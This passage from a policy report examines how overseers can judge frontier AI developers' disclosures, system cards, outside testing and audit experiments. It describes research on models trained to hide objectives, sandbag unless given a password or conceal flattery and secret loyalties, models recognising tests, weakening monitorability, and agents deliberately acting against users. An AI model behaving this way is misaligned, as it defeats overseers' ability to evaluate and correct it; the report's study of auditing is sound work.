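| Wan and colleagues | University researchers scored 13 companies | 100 indicators | Average 40 out of 100; IBM highest at 95, xAI and Midjourney lowest at 14 | 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024, 40 in 2025 |
| Future of Life Institute | Seven outside experts graded nine companies | 37 indicators in six areas | Anthropic highest with a C+; xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed | Since winter 2025, one company up, four down, three unchanged, one new |
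| Wang and colleagues | University researchers scored 16 companies | 30 yes-or-no indicators | Average 53%; OpenAI highest at 83%, Apple lowest at 13% | None, because they scored companies once, on evidence up to December 2024 |

The fall in the transparency index from 58 to 40 probably overstates the decline in disclosure, because Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators for 2025 and added companies, including Chinese ones for the first time. But some companies did stop disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

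Much of that index, such as the points for reporting water use or how a company pays data workers, has little to do with release decisions. On more relevant subjects, companies generally published tests of their models' capabilities and risks, but gave outsiders too little detail to repeat them. Training compute was among the subjects they disclosed least. None adequately reported how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, so an overseer can't tell whether a model passed a safety test because it behaves well or because it had seen the questions.

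The scores also depend on how much effort companies put into the index. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted their own reports, while researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. This may be partly because those companies are more open in general and partly because they had staff who answered the questions.

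#### How much rests on judgement

The Future of Life Institute's experts relied the most on their own judgement. They gave each company a letter grade in each area without giving any indicator a fixed weight, and the institute averaged the grades. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

Small differences in scoring can change a company's overall grade. The institute's table lists OpenAI's average of 2.28 as a C, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, which was its grade six months earlier. If three of the seven experts had raised OpenAI from a C to a C+ in a single area, it would have kept the C+. At one point, the report's text gives OpenAI's new grade as a C+.

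The institute is also an advocate on AI risk, and some of its indicators reflect that. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing give an overseer no information about a particular model: whether the company answered the institute's survey, and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe.

Wang and colleagues tried to make scoring less subjective by turning eight broad promises into yes-or-no questions. The two scorers initially agreed on only 363 of 480 answers, or about 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Vague promises caused much of the disagreement. Some companies also got credit without taking any action. For example, a company that made no audio or image models could get full marks for watermarking them.

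The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 got zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure fits the company scores it describes. Some of the 11 don't develop many models, and others may have good security that they prefer not to describe, so a zero doesn't mean that a company leaves its weights unguarded.

The same problem affects the question that matters most to government overseers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government. They got it because they had announced agreements with the US testing institute, regardless of what they had shared. A company that regularly briefed officials without announcing it would have scored zero.

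A company's rank can change greatly with the questions a study asks. OpenAI came first in the White House study and second in the safety index, but in the 2025 transparency index it was second to last among the six companies that have appeared in every edition. A regulator using such a ranking to decide whom to inspect would first have to check that the indicators matched its own concerns.

The scorecards are more useful for tracking specific promises. The Future of Life Institute's experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Anyone can check this finding by comparing two versions of a policy, so it depends less on the experts' grading. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the changes as a sign that the voluntary system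 is weakening before governments have a lasting replacement.

### A checklist for test results

A company-wide score can't tell an overseer whether to believe a particular test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for that purpose, after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Among other things, a developer should report:

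- the exact version of the model tested, and which safeguards were on
- how many times testers ran each test, and how uncertain the result is
- how human experts did on the same questions
- what results would have led the company to a different conclusion
- how long staff had to interpret the results before release
- any notable disagreement about what the results meant

The last two would have exposed the rush to test GPT-4o and the engineers' objections to launching Challenger. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion by perfectly describing a bad test. If details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues would let the developer show them to an independent body, which would publicly confirm that it had seen them.

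*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because they were among the most detailed at the time. Of the 23 criteria counted, 16 were partly met by at least one report, but no report met the other seven. None included a sample question or a full account of how testers had tried to bring out the model's abilities, and none specified what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion.

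| Report | Best-reported test: criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Some omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models, which made the results look like steady progress. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest.

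OpenAI's report on o3 used an easier format of a virology troubleshooting test, with one correct answer per question. In that format, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio, the biosecurity group behind the test, ran the harder format it recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. An overseer who saw only OpenAI's result could have concluded that o3 was no more capable than o1 and needed no new safeguards.

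These findings also involve judgement. All three researchers had helped write the standard they were applying, and the companies had published their reports before that standard existed. For most tests, two researchers scored the report separately, then all three settled disagreements, sometimes by majority vote. The researchers published their reasons and invited the companies to object before finishing. They thought reporting had become more detailed over time, but three reports from one spring can't establish a trend.

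Overseers with different jobs may also need different versions of the same results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a more permissive format that links test results to the underlying data and presents them differently to different kinds of reader. A director could then start with the conclusion, while a government tester could start with the individual runs.

### Late and missing system cards

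Even a good report helps no one until the developer publishes it. Three releases in 2025 caused disputes because the system card came late or not at all. The table compares them with some releases whose system cards came out on time.

| Model | Release | System card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025, labelled experimental | Mid-April 2025 | About three weeks |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None | — |
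| o3 (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | None |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | None |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | Six weeks |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 7 April 2026, to partners | 7 April 2026 | None |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | None |

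Google told TechCrunch that it hadn't published a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro because the release was experimental, and that it would publish one when the model became generally available. It published a short card before then and expanded it later. The version that Reed and colleagues scored is dated 27 June, three months after the public first got access to the model. OpenAI told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get a separate card because it was not a frontier model. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, posted that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but xAI didn't publish the results until August.

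OpenAI's explanation is the most defensible, because it released the stronger o3 two days later with a full card. But OpenAI and Google both relied on labels they had chosen themselves. As with the launch of ChatGPT, a duty to report would work better if it depended on who can use the model. California's duty to publish has no exception for experimental releases as such, though it covers only models above the compute threshold.

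The table deliberately includes the disputed cases, so it can't show how common late cards are. Even the cards published on time came out on the day of release, so an overseer who relied on them could not have acted before the release. In the example release, a card as late as Grok 4's would appear on day 112.

### Outside testing on the record

System cards and company surveys also give some idea of who tested a model before its release. The Future of Life Institute collected this information for companies' main models as of 3 June 2026.

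| Model | Outside testers on record | When they finished |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Apollo Research, SecureBio, the security firm Irregular, and the US and British government testers | After broad internal use |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Britain's AI Security Institute | Not specified |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis | Not specified |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio and others | Before broad internal use |
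| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | None specified | — |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai, China) | None; Z.ai confirmed in the survey that it commissioned no such tests | — |
| DeepSeek V4 (China) | None mentioned publicly | — |

OpenAI named the most government testers and disclosed when the tests ended. Its answer also shows that if outsiders had found GPT-5.5 dangerous to use inside the company, staff would already have been using it. Meta's order of external testing and internal use was better. A company that doesn't disclose the timing avoids this comparison, so an index that rewards disclosure should give OpenAI some credit for an answer that makes it look worse.

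OpenAI and Google told the institute that no outside tester had more than three weeks of continuous access. Both companies have the final say over what their cards include about the testers' findings. OpenAI checks its summaries with the testers for accuracy, but some findings stay private, including some from the US and British governments, which prefer not to publish everything. A short paragraph in a card may therefore summarise a long report that government officials have read in full.

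None of the nine companies had an independent expert check the company's own safety tests, which is different from having the expert run new ones. None reported a controlled trial measuring how much its current main model helps people cause harm. Anthropic had run such trials for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and an overseer would have to decide whether those results still applied to Opus 4.7.

### What an overseer could decide from one system card

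OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 is one of the more complete recent examples. The description below relies on the Future of Life Institute's summary of the card and on OpenAI's answers to the institute's survey.

| An overseer's question | What OpenAI disclosed | What the overseer could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Which version did testers use? | The final round of tests used the version OpenAI released; outsiders also got early versions | The final results apply to the product, but some outside results may not |
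| How capable is it? | "High" but not "Critical" for biological and chemical risk and for cybersecurity | OpenAI's own framework requires safeguards before release |
| How many attempts did it get? | 16 at each challenge in one set of hacking tests, three in another | How much weight to give a failure |
| Do the safeguards hold? | British testers examined prototypes; a prize for breaking the biological safeguards | That people tried to break them, but not how often they succeeded |
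| What counted against release? | Slightly more misaligned than earlier models; one set of hacking tests had become too easy | Which questions to ask next |
| Can it manipulate people? | Nothing | Nothing |

The number of attempts a model is allowed can greatly change its test results. For the first set of hacking tests, OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts worked. A model that succeeds on only 10% of attempts would pass such a test about 72% of the time. This measure is sensible for attackers who can keep trying, but a reader who mistook it for the success rate of a single attempt would badly overestimate the model. Testing with few attempts can instead lead readers to underestimate a model. One that succeeds half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing three attempts in a row, but only about a one-in-65,000 chance of failing 16 in a row.

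OpenAI judged that GPT-5.5 fell short of the Critical level for cybersecurity because the model could not, on its own, produce a complete working attack on well-defended real systems. An overseer can question that argument, for example by asking how much computing power the testers let the model use. xAI gave readers less to evaluate in its model card for Grok 4.1, which reported increases in deception and manipulation but didn't assign the model a risk level. Z.ai published GLM-5's score of 43.2% on finding software vulnerabilities as a measure of skill, not as part of a risk assessment.

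The GPT-5.5 evidence is weakest on safeguards. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt technique that got past its safeguards on all five biological test questions. The contest ran from 23 April to 22 June 2026, so the launch-day card could not reflect its results, and participants had to keep their findings confidential. The institute's summary gives no failure rate for the safeguards in earlier tests. A safeguard that fails once in 20 attempts would call for a different decision from one that fails once in 20,000, particularly for a model at the High level.

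The summary also has no date for the last test result or the decision to release, and no recommendation from OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. Before agreeing to the launch, a director with this card would still need to ask for the safeguards' failure rate, the group's recommendation and any objections from the people who ran the tests.

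## What experiments and independent reviews show about access

A director can ask a developer for a missing failure rate, but the developer can't report a problem it hasn't found. To study how often outsiders find such problems, researchers have planted a flaw in a model and asked auditors to look for it. Independent reviewers with access to nonpublic material have also examined real risk reports.

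### A model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues wrote fake documents about made-up biases in a reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. They trained a language model on these documents until it tried to give answers that the biased reward model would score highly, even when those answers were worse for users. They then trained it to conceal this objective and gave it to four teams who didn't know what was wrong with it. Several later experiments built on this work.

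Three teams that could examine a model's internal workings and training data found its hidden objective, while a fourth team that could only send the model questions and read its answers did not.

Four teams are too few to show how much the access mattered. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the restricted team. That team also lacked both the internals and the training data, so the result can't show which of them the other teams needed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) calls it unsurprising that auditors caught a flaw this broad and easy to trigger, especially if they had the training data. METR was worried about rarer and subtler flaws.

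### Looking for hidden abilities

A capability evaluation can mislead an overseer if the model conceals what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, most of whom worked at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested whether auditors could detect it.

One group trained two of five models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It also gave some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. An audit team of three or four people then had to work out which models were underperforming.

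In the first phase the auditors had 160 person-hours, about a working week for four people. They could question the models, examine their internals and read records of the tests. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagging all three sound ones. In the second phase they had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models on up to 16 correct answers. They caught the underperforming model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

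Retraining on a single correct answer was enough to bring out the full abilities of both underperforming models. It was a poor way to identify them, because models that were not underperforming sometimes improved too. But an overseer deciding on a release mainly needs to know what the model can do, not whether it was underperforming. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers include such training in their tests. Outside testers can do it only if the developer lets them modify a copy of the model.

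False alarms also affect whether a review is worthwhile. The earlier worked example assumed there were none. Suppose instead that a review finds half of the flawed models and wrongly flags every sound one, as in the first phase, and that each false alarm causes a loss of 20 units through further delay. The review would prevent an expected loss of 25 units but cause losses of 10 from ordinary delay and 19 from false alarms, leaving society 4 units worse off.

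### Fifty-six flawed models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An AI auditor, which can repeat an investigation without remembering the answer, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the auditor's ten final guesses was right.

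| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and the results of a standard automated safety test | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that alters the model's internals to encourage honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and a second AI system that writes varied passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The most successful tool didn't need access to the model's internals, which seems to conflict with the experiment by Marks and colleagues. But it did require the auditor to give the model plain text to continue, outside the usual chat format, and many commercial services don't allow this. An agreement that promises testers "query access" should therefore specify which kinds of query they can make.

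Extra material sometimes made the auditor worse. When it had summaries from the automated safety test, it questioned the model about a third as often and spent much of that questioning following up on the test's suggestions. In two-thirds of the runs that offered a simpler version of the plain-text tool, the auditor never used it. Human auditors may use extra material better, but they too could spend a short review reading the developer's file instead of testing the model.

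Tools that read a model's internals did help in some cases. One group of models was biased against AI regulation, and the auditor detected this in only one of 16 runs with ordinary chat. It succeeded in eight runs with a tool that translates internal activity into recognisable topics, and in 15 with the best plain-text tool.

The auditor's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and concealed the flaw. Across all tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. In the earlier worked example, a review with a 22% chance of finding a flaw would barely be worth the delay.

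A hint about what to look for can make it much easier for auditors to find hidden behavior in a model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors who could only question the models detected none of the hidden loyalties until they knew whom the loyalty served. A tip from an employee might similarly help an auditor more than another week of testing.

None of these experiments can provide a detection rate for a real frontier model. Taylor and colleagues tested one audit team on ten models, counting those in a practice round. The people who trained the models were trying to defeat the auditors, so an accidental flaw might be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that it might instead be harder, because narrow training may leave clear traces for auditors to detect, whereas a flaw that arises during ordinary training may be more diffuse.

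### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports on real models. Two reviews covered the risk of sabotage, in which a model's own actions contribute to a later catastrophe, and a third covered the risk from models that automate research and development.

| Review | Dates | What METR saw besides the public report | METR's view of Anthropic's conclusion |
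|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | The unredacted report, an internal review, sample test data, answers to questions | Agreed |
| Sabotage, Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February to 12 March 2026 | Five redacted passages, a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreed |
| Automated research, Opus 4.6 and weaker models | Published 8 May 2026 | Other non-public material | Agreed, because of evidence from after release |

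#### A corrected answer

In the 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions in writing. One was that training hadn't pressured the model to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem. Anthropic first replied that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that it might not have been, and parts of the risk report changed as a result.

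This is evidence for asking developers written questions, even when nobody suspects them of lying. METR also wanted to compare Anthropic's answers with those of employees who hadn't seen them. It interviewed only one such employee before publishing, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It couldn't check the company's estimates of how much the effective compute used for the new model had increased over earlier ones.

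An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems, though some of the final issues were new. Anthropic (2025) largely agreed with METR and with its own internal reviewers, and thought more time might have resolved some of the remaining disagreements.

The review took 69 days and began about three months after Opus 4's release. In the example release, a 69-day review that began on day 5, when internal use starts, would end on day 74, four days after the public launch.

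#### The staff survey

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) makes two major objections: Anthropic hadn't adequately investigated whether Opus 4.6 recognised when it was being tested, and it had little evidence that the model was too weak to be dangerous.

For the second point, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to the risk report, none of them believed that better tools could let the model replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But Anthropic disclosed in the system card that five had originally called this likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after the company followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them. An overseer could have spotted the discrepancy without confidential access by comparing the two public documents, but would have needed time to read both.

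Anthropic's private answers resolved some of METR's concerns and raised others. Anthropic disclosed that its tests of whether the model could secretly carry out harmful side tasks had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but more inclined to suspect errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

METR sent Anthropic a draft after two weeks, and Anthropic revised its report six days later. The changes let METR drop two significant issues and six minor ones. METR still agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", and was more confident in this because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

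#### Evidence from after the release

The May review relied even more on later evidence. METR (2026) found Anthropic's evidence about automated research inadequate and, from the risk report alone, would probably have rejected the conclusion. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research in question. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

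An overseer reviewing a model before release has no such later evidence. A careful overseer who had only Anthropic's file might have delayed a model that turned out not to pose this risk. The file needed better capability tests, which Anthropic could have run beforehand.

The review also applied only to Opus 4.6 and weaker models. As METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes, it didn't cover Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's partners had had for a month when METR published. A favourable review of one model is of little use to an overseer deciding about a stronger one.

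#### Who controls the review

Anthropic could veto publication of METR's Opus 4.6 review, although METR wants to limit this control to redactions in future. Anthropic also let METR disclose that the review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if it never appeared. METR rephrased its description of one minor issue to reveal less about the model's training, and said the change didn't affect its main conclusions.

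Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its right to request an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

### Reviews at other developers

METR has also worked with other companies. For example, it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and assessed its risks before the model came out in November 2025 (METR, 2025).

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. According to The Decoder, the public report documented 44 incidents in which AI agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR also wrote a private report for each company. Directors who knew about their company's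 private report could have asked for it.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much a reviewer depends on the developer's choice of data. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI defined the period under review as 7 to 13 July 2026. The investigators planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, which would have left them with incomplete records. METR (2026) reports that they returned twice in August, first to ask how OpenAI had put the data together, and then to work with a more complete set.

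### Test scores and test conditions

Reviewers with good access can still misread a test score, partly because a model may detect that it is being tested. If it behaves well for that reason, the test reveals little about how it will behave in ordinary use. Developers can search the model's written reasoning for signs that it detected the test, but METR thinks a model might detect a test without writing about it. Finding no such signs is therefore only weak evidence that the model did not detect the test.

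Scores also depend on how hard testers try to bring out a model's abilities. In AISI's earlier test on a simulated company network, Mythos Preview had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each (tokens are the small pieces of text that a model processes). According to AISI, some older models had only five attempts with that limit, plus ten or more that stopped at 10 million. A reader who didn't check these limits could mistake a difference in testing effort for a difference in ability.

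Test results can also change between versions of a model. Mythos Preview initially completed that network in three of ten attempts, and a later version completed it in six, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, two equally capable versions would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. But the later version also completed a simulated industrial system that no earlier model had, so the improvement was probably real. An overseer who approved the model based on the first result would have needed to hear about the second.

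#### The Astra network tests

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a much harder simulated network called Zero Energy. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in during every completed run without human help, although the designers had not deliberately included a way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed to break in.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. An overseer should also know the conditions of these runs, some of which are described in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

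| Test condition | How it affects the result | What an overseer could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards were off | Measures the underlying model, not the public product | What can a user do with the safeguards on? |
| No security team was watching | Probably made the attack easier | Would defenders have stopped it? |
| A setup error gave the model a head start | Made the attack easier | Does the model succeed without it? |
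| Testers used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra | May differ from the released model | What changed before launch? |
| GPT-6 Astra's score counts only finished runs | May overstate its reliability | How many runs didn't finish, and why? |

The result is still meaningful under these conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network, so the absence of defenders wasn't enough to make the task easy. Testing without safeguards is also the right way to find out what a thief could do with stolen weights. But it is a poor measure of what an ordinary customer could do, so an overseer also needs a separate test of the safeguards.

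AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before its launch, and published the results about two weeks after the launch. Officials with access to the findings could have used them before the model was released, but the public could not.

#### The monitoring report

The next day, AISI released *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), which found that many of the properties that help people and software oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

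A model's test score can depend heavily on which runs the testers count. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off and calculated the success rate only from runs in which the model attempted the task. The model refused in 64% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. If AISI had counted refusals as failures, the success rate would have been only 36% as high.

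The rate can legitimately be calculated with or without the refusals. An overseer worried about a model that has already decided to misbehave would want them left out, while one estimating how often the problem would arise under the test's instructions would want them included. Neither overseer can make their judgement from a file that gives the rate without the number of refusals.

### What to put in the file

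The standard for reporting biological and chemical tests proposed by McCaslin and colleagues already asks for the model version, the safeguards and the number of runs. The experiments and reviews suggest that a file should also include:

- how many runs the model refused or didn't finish, and how the developer counted them
- results from before and after a serious attempt to bring out hidden abilities, including by retraining
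- how testers checked whether the model recognised the tests
- original survey answers, including any that people later changed
- how the developer chose the records it gave to outside reviewers
- what access and how much time reviewers had, and which objections they still held at the end

The last item would be especially useful to a board. Directors can't repeat METR's work, but they can ask why an objection remains and whether anyone could settle it before launch.

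These findings partly support the experts who favoured outside audits before deployment. METR's reviewers found mistakes that Anthropic's own process had missed, and the company corrected many of them. But Uuk and colleagues asked the experts to assume that audits worked well, and auditors in the experiments often missed planted flaws or wrongly flagged sound models. The results fit better with the warning from Brundage and colleagues that a basic audit can miss abilities that take skill to bring out.

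Charnock and colleagues expected written questions to deter lies. Such questions can also make a company check an assumption, as Anthropic did with one about its training.

The information OpenAI's directors lacked would have fitted on a page, because a board can check whether a review took place by looking at a record. METR was trying to judge whether a review was any good, which takes experts and time, and it still needed answers to dozens of questions after receiving long and mostly clear documents.

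The Opus 4.6 review suggests this could fit into a release schedule. If the developer in the example had a full draft of its risk report ready on day 5, reviewers working at the same pace would give their first comments on day 19, and the review would be public by day 34, six days before the partner preview. The reviewers would have to reach their conclusion without the weeks of public use that reassured METR, so the developer's own tests would have to be stronger.
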